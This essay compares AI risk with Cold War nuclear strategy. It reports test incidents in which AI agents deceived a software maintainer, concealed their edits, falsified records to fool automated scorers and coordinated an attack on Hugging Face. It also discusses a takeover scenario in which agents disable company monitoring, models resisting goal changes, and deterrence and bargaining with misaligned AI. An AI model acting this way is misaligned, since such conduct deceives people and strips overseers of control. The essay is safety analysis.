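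In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI's own choices made this easier. Its staff deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. They didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone, because they thought this was unnecessary for models trained to behave well. Some runs also contained an error that led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But the agent also misbehaved in other runs, where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI is still unsure when the agent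 thought its targets were real and when it thought they were part of a test.

### Malfunction or opposition

Both sets of investigators trace the behaviour to the task. AISI describes an agent that kept searching for ways to finish its challenge and found that deception was one of them. On this reading, the agents malfunctioned by pursuing their assigned goal too hard and by forbidden means, and were not opposing the people in charge. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the stories in which a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

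Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, is more alarmed. Writing for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says the attack feels more than halfway to "full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might alter a test so that it passed. She expects that within another six months the most capable agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. These agents could recruit newer models and disable the company's monitoring, and might end up running the company. She concedes that the agents in July were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

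One reader of her essay suggested that the system was only trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment helped it do so. If so, it should stop trying once the task is complete or out of reach, and should behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. An opponent would keep its aims from one task to the next, deceive the people supervising it and resist when they tried to stop it.

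Much of the evidence from July fits a malfunction better than hostility to human control. Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It classed 97 as interested in the automated scorer, though the investigators did not have time to check the results closely. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and in every case the investigators saw, the agent's stated purpose was to fool the scorer and not a person. When Hugging Face cut off the intruders, some of those still running noted that they had lost access and decided to wait.

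Some of the agents' behaviour fits less easily with the usual fear that an AI will resist being switched off because it cannot finish its work once it is off. The agents often helped each other when it did nothing for their own task, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. At least one agreed to an experiment after another asked it to accept "permadeath". The volunteers gave up their own runs for a group that no human had asked them to join. A researcher at OpenAI offered the mundane explanation that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The British case weakens the claim that only automated scorers are at risk of deception, because that agent lied to a person,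 though again for the sake of its task.

On balance, the July evidence supports malfunction better than opposition. It also shows that malfunction can produce some of the behavior expected of an opponent, including coordination, concealment and attacks on third parties. Deception has the same effect on the victim whether an agent is trying to finish a task or acting out of malice, but the remedies would differ. Giving agents solvable tasks and tighter limits on internet access should do a lot to prevent malfunction, but would only hinder an opponent.

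### The sceptics

Several commentators reject the language used to discuss these incidents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a civilisation and their attack as a conspiracy. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, replies that such words treat software as human and distract attention from OpenAI's failures. She argues that even "thinking" and "wanting" imply sentience. Klonick (2026), writing before the investigators reported, complains in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

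Olson is right that nothing in the reports shows sentience, but the argument about the opponent doesn't require it. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it still responds to every good move by playing to win. In this sense, a system has an aim if it keeps changing what it does to reach the same result. This distinguishes an AI agent from Kahn's computer. Olson's point about OpenAI's failures also fits this argument, because if building an opponent gives it its aims, the builders are responsible for them.

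Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a more general scepticism in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. As Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet. They think it is important but reject the idea that it will end human life. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises their view that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives companies and governments many chances to intervene.

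The July incidents are a problem for that last claim. The agents did their damage during tests, and most of those in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. AISI concludes that harm may come from capable agents inside a research organisation as well as from people who misuse public models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test with access to the live internet is effectively a deployment, and that ordinary precautions would have prevented both incidents. AISI's account partly supports them, since its staff had left internet access open and had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time.

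If they are right, the machine never becomes an opponent, and the central argument misdescribes the danger. Its conclusion about deterrence still holds, because a malfunction can't be deterred any more than an electrical fault can. Engineers prevent electrical faults through the way they build and test the wiring. Whether the July agents malfunctioned or were beginning to act as opponents, the Cold War record of deterring Moscow gives no assurance that people can control them. The dispute matters far more when deciding whether to build such systems carefully or not to build the most powerful ones at all.

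### What developers can do to a model

People who worry about AI have one advantage over the nuclear strategists because they can study the possible opponent from the inside. From 1957 to 1961, American analysts worried about missiles that Khrushchev did not have, partly because they could not see what he knew and intended. The investigators at OpenAI read about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning. Cotra had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. She learned from the records that she was wrong, and the corrected account was public less than seven weeks after the attack.

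Agents had falsified at least some entries in about 7 per cent of those records, apparently as small experiments. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through it, although copies of that model had joined in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

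Developers can also copy a model and put it in the same situation repeatedly. AISI ran Mythos 5 through its challenge 43 times and found unsanctioned actions in nine of the runs. Historians cannot rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis to learn how often Khrushchev would back down. However, AISI warns against generalising from its unusual test conditions, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Copying may also help AI opponents coordinate. Agents in the Hugging Face attack often understood one another's cryptic messages immediately. The investigators suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same model, or similar models, working on similar tasks.

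A developer who dislikes what a model does can retrain it, whereas the United States could not rewrite the preferences of the Soviet leadership. Neither incident offers evidence of how well retraining works against this kind of behaviour.

Finally, developers can switch a model off. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. OpenAI deactivated the research model after the attack and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The United States could not have disabled a hostile government without fighting the war its strategists were trying to prevent. But someone has to notice the problem before switching a model off. The agents in AISI's runs had been misbehaving since 25 July, three days before the alarm. In the Hugging Face case, many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators never learned why. Hugging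 Face locked out the rest the next day. Deactivating the model also prevented the investigators from questioning it.

AI developers have all these advantages only until they lose control. Cotra's scenario is frightening because the hidden agents would go after the monitoring first, and developers would then become less able to inspect their models without noticing the change. The strategists of the 1950s could neither inspect nor switch off their opponent, but they did not expect to lose powers they already had. AI developers can lose theirs, so they benefit most from using them early.

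### Where the opponent is still human

In misuse, the opponent is the person using the model, so none of this applies. AISI switched off the filters in its tests partly to find out what a capable human attacker could do with the models. Rehman's controls on people, such as locks and chains of command, apply directly here, though they are harder to enforce on software than on warheads.

States also still face rival governments, and American analysts can misread Beijing as they misread Moscow. But a state may face a human and a machine opponent together. Zweibelson's article opens with a fictional scenario set in 2030, in which an American AGI persuades Washington that only it can stop a Chinese AGI, and Washington voluntarily gives it control of the country's defences out of fear of its rival. The Chinese system treats this as a threat, and the two destroy each other along with most of modern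 technology. Rehman describes a less exotic route to the same problem, in which one state feeds false data to another's military AI to confuse it and accidentally damages the safeguards that kept the system's behaviour acceptable.

The missile gap is the most useful precedent for cases that involve both a rival government and a machine that may become the opponent. In the late 1950s, American experts overestimated the Soviet missile programme and helped to speed up an American build-up that Moscow was not yet matching. The missiles the United States built in response stayed under its control. If American experts overestimated a Chinese AI programme, they might hurry the development of a system that did not stay under American control.

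## Whether threats and bargains could work on an AI system

If an AI system came to pursue its own aims and people could no longer simply correct it, they might still try to influence it as the United States influenced the Soviet Union, by threatening to hurt it or offering it a deal. Both methods depend on what the system wants and what it expects people to do next.

In Schelling's writing on threats, a threat needs four conditions to work. The opponent must value something the threatener can harm, understand the threat, believe that the threatener will carry it out, and expect to be spared if it complies. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pointed out that a man who threatens to shoot if you take one more step is also promising not to shoot if you stop.

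Soviet leaders met these conditions well enough. They had cities, armies and their own hold on power to lose. American strategists worried most about whether Moscow would believe their threats, because a president who used nuclear weapons to defend West Berlin would have put American cities at risk. They worried less about whether Moscow would trust the promise of peace if it held back. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union during the four years when only Americans had the bomb, which gave Moscow some reason to trust that promise.

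### Threatening a machine

A misaligned AI would probably value something that people can take away. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and freedom of action, so systems with very different aims would all have a reason to want computing power and to avoid shutdown. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) repeats this standard argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, but he also explains why people would struggle to use those wants as leverage. Nuclear threats worked by putting territory and populations at risk. An AI may have neither, and the data centres that run it may stand inside human cities, so attacking them could kill many people. Goldstein adds that germs would not affect an AI and that nuclear weapons might threaten it no more than other weapons do. That last point is doubtful, since software still needs chips, buildings and electricity, but people need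 most of those too, so destroying them would also harm people.

Copying weakens the threat further. If one copy of a system has reached computers that its developers do not control, deleting another copy does little to hinder the system's goals. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that copies with identical goals act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. In that case, only a threat to every copy would endanger those goals.

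The threat of shutdown won't deter every system. A system whose aim ends with its current task loses nothing if people switch it off afterwards, and at least one agent in the July attack on Hugging Face accepted "permadeath" for the sake of an experiment. But Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein cite laboratory tests in which models resisted attempts to change their goals. People would need to know which kind of system they faced before they could choose a threat.

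Language models seem to have little trouble understanding threats. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tests of working out what others believe. A limited threat also requires both sides to see the same limit. Schelling argued that wars stay limited when both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

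Goldstein illustrates the problem with a simple game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by limiting the war only if it expects the other to do the same. American and Soviet leaders could form that expectation partly because each could offer to spare the other's cities. People can't make that offer to an AI with no cities, so even if it fully understood a threat, it might not know what limits they would keep to in a conflict.

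The hardest problem for nuclear strategists was making threats believable. This is easy for AI developers at first, because a company risks little by switching off a misbehaving model, and companies retire old models all the time. The threat of shutdown becomes less believable once people depend on the system or it has spread. Salib and Goldstein cite a RAND report's argument that stopping a rogue AI might require a global internet shutdown. An AI could reasonably doubt that governments would do this over a minor offence, just as Kissinger doubted that anyone would believe a threat of all-out nuclear war.

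The promise to spare a system that complies is the first of the four conditions to fail. Salib and Goldstein point out that the law treats an AI system as its developer's property, to alter or delete at will. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the owner wants to replace it however well it behaves. If the system can work this out, it already expects the worst that people can do to it, and a threat gives it no further reason to comply. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the death penalty, since a court has no heavier punishment to deter someone who already faces execution from committing another crime.

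Ordinary product replacement is enough to cause this failure, even without superintelligence or an escape. The failure is also hard to fix, because a misaligned system that has behaved well may be waiting for a better opportunity, which gives developers a good safety reason to replace it. In the Cold War, Washington could leave the Soviet government in place and rely on its caution, but a developer that left a misaligned AI in place would be taking the risk that replacement is meant to avoid.

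### Why rational sides fight

A promise to spare an opponent is half of a bargain, and political scientists have a standard theory of why bargains fail. James Fearon published it in 1995 in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises the puzzle he began with. Because war destroys things that both sides want, both should prefer to divide the prize roughly in line with their military strength instead of fighting.

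Suppose that side A has a 30 per cent chance of winning and that war would destroy a fifth of the prize. From fighting, A expects 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the original prize, and side B expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. These add up to 0.8, so avoiding war leaves an extra 0.2 for the two sides to divide. Any agreement that gives A between 0.24 and 0.44 leaves both sides at least as well off as war would.

Fearon found two main reasons why rational sides might still fight, one of which is private information. If A and B each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so neither can trust what the other says.

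Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between people and AI. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and the two sides would have no earlier war to learn from. He argues that they could disagree about the odds even if both found the outcome equally hard to predict, because they may analyse the same evidence differently and people may be overconfident. Someone who thinks that AI systems can never be more than obedient tools, for example, will put the human chance of victory at 100 per cent and see no reason to negotiate.

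### A deal that neither side can trust

Fearon's other main cause of war is that the sides cannot commit to a deal. They may agree on the odds of winning and know of a deal they both prefer to war, yet fight because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break the deal.

A worked example shows how this could happen between humans and an AI that is growing stronger. The two sides have 100 to divide in each of two periods, today and tomorrow. If they go to war, each side loses 15 once, and the winner of a war today takes everything in both periods. Humans would win with probability 0.7 today and 0.05 tomorrow.

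If humans fight today, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 today. Tomorrow the AI could expect 0.95 × 100 − 15 = 80 from a war, so it would accept no less, leaving humans at most 20. Humans fight because peace is worth at most 120 to them, which is less than the 125 they expect from war.

The AI can expect only 0.3 × 200 − 15 = 45 from that war. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 140 over the two periods and the AI 60. But even if humans took all 100 today, the AI would have to settle for 60 tomorrow, when it could expect 80 from fighting. It might sincerely want to promise today that it will accept the 60, since 60 is better than 45, but nothing would make it keep that promise tomorrow.

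If the probability stays at 0.7, the two sides can agree to split each period's 100 into 70 for humans and 30 for the AI, which again comes to 140 and 60. Neither would want to break the agreement, because a war tomorrow would be worth only 70 − 15 = 55 to humans and 30 − 15 = 15 to the AI.

| Outcome | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 125 | 45 |
| Best peace for humans if their odds fall to 0.05 | 100 + 20 = 120 | 0 + 80 = 80 |
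| Deal that both prefer to war but cannot trust | 100 + 40 = 140 | 0 + 60 = 60 |
| Deal that holds if the odds stay at 0.7 | 70 + 70 = 140 | 30 + 30 = 60 |

With the other numbers unchanged, humans would keep the peace if their chance of winning tomorrow stayed above 0.10, or if the damage from war to each side exceeded 17.5. Peace survived the Soviet nuclear build-up partly because, once both sides had large arsenals, each would have lost more in a war than it could hope to gain. Switching off an AI early would do people far less harm. They therefore have more reason to act before the odds turn against them, and an AI that foresees this has more reason to strike first.

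The example assumes that the AI's power jumps between the two periods. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a jump like this: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves. He reports a later argument by Fearon that rational sides can often manage a gradual shift by bargaining, so sudden shifts are especially dangerous.

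Some of the obvious things to bargain over would shift power. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute. Goldstein compares this with the Golan Heights, where compromise is difficult because whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage.

He therefore suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, which in the example would keep tomorrow's odds from falling so far. He also suggests ways to give the two sides more in common. One adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that nuclear powers publish price lists for acts of war, and might match each human city with a cluster of computers. Another is to give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any war could stop at a border. A territory would give an AI something to lose, but it would also make the AI stronger by giving it a base that people did not control.

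### Paying for peace with legal rights

Salib and Goldstein propose to solve the problem by giving AI systems something worth keeping. They start from a game in which an AI and humanity each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. "Attack" covers anything meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
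|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. The exact figures are arbitrary, but their order matters, and that order depends on the assumption that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce other games. For example, if each side had a second-strike capability, striking first would gain it less. An AI with hidden copies might have that capability, but humanity might not.

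A right against deletion and retraining would address the acts an AI would fear, but it would be a fragile basis for peace. In one model, such a right raises the AI's payoff for obeying people who exploit it from 0 to 1,500, while humans keep 3,500. The AI then prefers obedience to mutual war, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. These preferences require payoffs above 1,000 for the AI and above 3,000 for humans. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is less than 4,000 to share, so no split can satisfy both. An AI would also doubt the promise, because every improvement in its position leaves people worse off and they could change the law later.

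Salib and Goldstein prefer the right to make contracts, together with the rights to own property and to sue for damages. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, they note that the law already gives such rights to corporations and nation-states. Contracts would work for ordinary trade but not as a peace treaty, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue. In a trade, people might provide computing power that an AI could use for its own goals in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each trade would leave both sides slightly better off, and over many years the gains could far exceed what either could seize in a war.

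Property rights and access to the courts would help with two of Schelling's conditions. An AI that owned property would have something to lose, and one that could rely on the courts would have reason to expect to keep it. Salib and Goldstein argue that fines and other penalties could then deter an AI as they deter a company.

Suppose that, in the worked example, peace makes tomorrow's 100 larger because the two sides trade. Humans who took all 100 today would need at least 25 tomorrow to match what they could expect from fighting today, and the AI would need 80. Trade would therefore have to add only 5 if the AI accepted 80 and left humans the rest. A stronger AI has little reason to be so generous. A war tomorrow would be worth −10 to humans and 80 to the AI. If the two sides shared the gains from avoiding that war equally, trade would have to add 40 for humans to do as well as they would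 by fighting today.

Whether trade could add that much depends on what people could sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at every task can gain by leaving some tasks to others. An AI's time might become so valuable that the AI would pay people to do the less valuable work. But comparative advantage shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them, not that it is better than taking the land and electricity they use. People's work could be worth less than those resources, just as horses could still work after engines arrived but were no longer worth the cost of their feed.

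Courts have a similar limit, since they can enforce a judgment only against a party that cannot defy the state. If an AI became powerful enough to defy the state, only the value of future trade could restrain it. Salib and Goldstein also consider the worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, and conclude that the incentive for peace outweighs it. That may be true while humans and AI systems are closely matched in power. But if trade helps the AI gain power faster, it also lowers humans' chances of winning a later conflict, which gives them a stronger reason to fight now.

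### Language models in a nuclear crisis

All of this is theory. The closest thing to an experiment is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

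Payne adapted the available moves from Kahn's "escalation ladder", which ranks the steps between a diplomatic quarrel and all-out nuclear war. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intended move and chose its actual move, which could differ, so it could bluff. Both moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had made the move could tell it was accidental.

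Threats seldom made an opponent retreat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and after only 18 per cent of those that were at least a tactical nuclear strike. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, although only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight available forms of concession, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, even when it was losing.

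The models also responded to each other's past behavior. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and followed through, and its opponents escalated because they trusted it to hold back. It lost all four of those games against the other models. With a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight games. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but often went further once they rose. The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would act.

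Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But his figures mostly measure compellence, Schelling's term for making an opponent change what it is already doing, which is harder than deterrence. They would miss a threat that kept an opponent from attacking in the first place, because there would be no retreat to count. The study gives better evidence on whether the models understood threats. They clearly did, since they wrote at length about credibility and how the other side would interpret their moves.

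Payne's simulation provides little evidence of how a model would respond to a threat against itself. The cities at risk belonged to an imaginary state, and the model lost nothing when they were destroyed. Payne gave each model a country, a leader's personality and a way to win. Payne made one leader unpredictable by design and wrote into some scenarios that a player's opportunity might not come again, which Claude then gave as a reason to press on. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed markedly under a deadline, which suggests that much of the models' behaviour came from Payne's setup.

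The models' refusal to concede could be an exception. Payne suggests that training may have left them able to learn escalation but not surrender, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A habit from training might carry over to a model's dealings with its developers, but a judgement about an imaginary country's reputation probably would not. A more direct test would threaten something the model itself was trying to achieve, and offer to drop the threat if the model stopped.

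### Which systems could keep a bargain

Bargaining has no use when either side has overwhelming power. If people can reliably switch a system off, they do not need its consent. Goldstein also sets aside systems far stronger than humanity, since people don't negotiate with ants. Between these extremes, much depends on how long the system's aims last. An agent that wants only to finish its present task has no use for property or a promise about next year, so its developers would do better to change the task than to bargain with it.

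Threats and bargains are most likely to work on a system of roughly human power whose aims last beyond a single task and which could achieve much of what it wants with a modest share of resources. People would have to control something it needed, such as computing power, and its strength would have to grow slowly enough for today's terms to remain worth keeping. These conditions might be looser for a system that could prove what it would do later. Writing about bargaining between AIs, DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. People would still need a way to check such a commitment for themselves.

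Even with a system of this kind, people would have to make the first concession by leaving it running, with resources of its own, while they could still shut it down and knew that its goals differed from theirs.

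## How well the danger is understood

Before leaving an AI system running, people would have to judge what it could do with the time and resources they allowed it. Nuclear strategists seem to have had an easier task. On the usual view, they knew how powerful the bomb was and could concentrate on how governments would behave, while AI risk strategists also have to argue about what the AI itself could do.

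Americans knew most about the bomb itself and least about the effects of a nuclear war. A physicist may know how hard a bomb will explode without knowing how far its fires will spread, and may know both without knowing what a war with thousands of bombs would do to the world's harvests.

### Calculation before the first test

Physicists worked out a good deal about atomic bombs before the first test in July 1945. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) goes back to a paper that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in March 1940 on building a "superbomb" from uranium, and to Robert Serber's *Los Alamos Primer* of April 1943.

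They could calculate because a bomb depends on quantities that a laboratory can measure, such as the chance that a neutron will react with a given nucleus. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, trace one such line of work to 1935, when two physicists reported that neutrons split lithium-6, a light form of lithium, into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. At a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942, Emil Konopinski suggested tritium as a fuel for a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller later called this "a mere guess". *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) argues that it was more than a guess, because pre-war evidence already pointed to tritium and Konopinski probably knew the physicist who had produced that evidence.

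Teller had also suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy they released might ignite the next layer of air, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project. Hans Bethe, who ran the project's theoretical division, said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

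In a 1946 report, Teller, Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin argued that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would heat the air with how fast electrons would radiate energy away as light. Most of that light would escape because air is transparent. If the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, the reaction would die out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so wherever they were unsure, they assumed whatever made ignition most likely. For instance, they assumed that every pair of nuclei that touched would react.

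The losses still exceeded the gains, by a ratio of about 1.6 at the narrowest, according to the passage reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* No bomb then under consideration could reach the temperature at which the margin was that narrow, according to the lines quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even so, the three physicists called for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

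This is the best evidence for the usual view. Physicists showed that a possible end of the world would not happen by comparing two quantities, without having to try it. Not everyone found such arguments comforting. At the first test, the flash lasted so long that James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Before the underwater test of 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist from another field, objected that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what happens under new conditions. Bethe (1946), answering similar fears in public that March, called the concern "very well taken".

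### Castle Bravo

Bridgman worried about what a calculation leaves out. Eight years later, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini on 1 March 1954 gave the United States an example, though one far short of the end of the world. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15, still the largest of any American test. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

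The usual explanation is that the designers failed to count more than half of the lithium in the bomb as fuel. About 40 per cent of it was lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, and tritium fuses readily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly treated as inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6.

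Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the test's unexpectedly large yield to the lithium. So does *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which considers whether a court should stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth. It takes the Bravo example from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who used it to show how a scientific model can omit something vital.

Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, say this explanation is false. They agree that the designers knew little about lithium-7. Between March and July 1954, the estimated chance that a fast neutron would make tritium from it rose more than sixfold. But when Los Alamos simulated the explosion with modern codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got a similar answer using that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw, perhaps in the equations for how materials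 behave under extreme pressure and heat, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

The correction makes Bravo a better warning about models. Once physicists find a missing reaction, they can add it to the next calculation, but in this case an apparently wrong explanation circulated for decades, even inside Los Alamos. Bravo's designers nevertheless knew what kind of event to expect. They got the yield wrong by a factor of more than two, which was disastrous for people downwind, but a strategist planning an attack on a city would have reached much the same conclusions from the predicted yield as from the actual one.

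### Fallout, electrical damage and fire

Scientists were less sure how an explosion affects its surroundings. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) is an early Los Alamos estimate of how radioactive many bombs would make the air. Reines warned that the result was probably accurate only to within a factor of 20.

Physicists also underestimated the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that drives currents through wires. They had expected nuclear explosions to give off electrical signals because ordinary ones do, but *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects* notes that they took years to see how serious the effect might be. On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a warhead 250 miles above the Pacific. Streetlights went out in Hawaii, nearly 900 miles away. *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret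 Nuclear Test* (Boatman, 2022) reports that the pulse was far larger than theory had suggested. A retired Los Alamos physicist told Boatman that forecasters at the time could probably manage only a one-dimensional calculation and in some sense "had no idea what was going to happen".

The test did more harm in space, where Boatman reports that it damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. According to National Geographic's *Why the U.S. once set off a nuclear bomb in space*, the explosion created a belt of trapped radiation that was stronger than scientists had predicted and lasted at least ten years. On the ground, only about 1 per cent of Hawaii's streetlights failed, and engineers kept arguing about what that meant. More than 25 years later, Vittitoe's *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* found that predictions in studies of such pulses still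 ranged from severe destruction to no damage.

The neglect of fire is stranger, because American planners knew that Hiroshima had burned. Yet their war plans counted only blast damage for more than half a century, according to the Belfer Center's synopsis of Lynn Eden's book *Whole World on Fire*. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes Eden, a Stanford researcher, as writing that a nuclear firestorm would reach two to five times farther than blast damage. In her main example, a 300-kiloton weapon explodes over the Pentagon and its fires engulf 45 to 60 square miles.

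In *Whole World on Fire*, Eden attributes the neglect of fire damage in nuclear war planning to habit. The Air Force believed in precision bombing, so it learned to predict blast damage to chosen targets very well, and expert communities outside the military reinforced that preference. According to the book, predictions of fire damage nearly entered the war plans in the early 1990s but never did. As one result, the United States built far more warheads than its own plans required.

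A specialist in weapons effects attacked Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* in *Physics Today*, complaining that newcomers sometimes "discover" what a field has long known and then see a conspiracy to hide it. Eden's explanation does not need a conspiracy, since an organisation can neglect a subject because nobody's job depends on it. If the specialists did know about fire, the planning looks worse, because strategists were still relying on damage estimates that left fire out.

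### What a war would do

Smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth enough to ruin harvests. Scientists did not propose this effect, called nuclear winter, until 1983, by which time the superpowers had built tens of thousands of warheads. Kahn could not have taken it into account in 1960, when he predicted that most survivors of a nuclear war could lead normal and happy lives.

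In later work, many of the expected deaths occur away from the battlefield. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues in which famine could kill more people than the weapons do, including people in countries that took no part in the war. The study assumes that the world's food trade would stop. *X-risk News of the Week* (Conn, 2016) summarises a warning from the climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon that even a small regional nuclear war could threaten everyone. But a research team studied whether AI could wipe out humanity by firing all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, and one of its members wrote in Scientific American that the team had concluded some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

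Nuclear strategists understood nuclear weapons far better than they understood what a nuclear war would do. They advised presidents for decades without knowing about nuclear winter, which might have killed more people than all the effects they counted. Anyone who dismisses AI risk strategists for reasoning about a poorly understood catastrophe would have to dismiss much of nuclear strategy too.

### Measuring a model after training

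With AI, the uncertainty starts with the technology itself. A bomb's designers choose each part for a purpose and calculate what it will contribute, whereas an AI developer chooses the data, model size and training method, then tests the finished model to find out what it can do. Some of the inputs are easy to count. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) likens the specialised chips that advanced models need to the enriched uranium that bombs need. But the number of chips is a much weaker guide to a model's abilities than the amount of fuel is to a bomb's yield.

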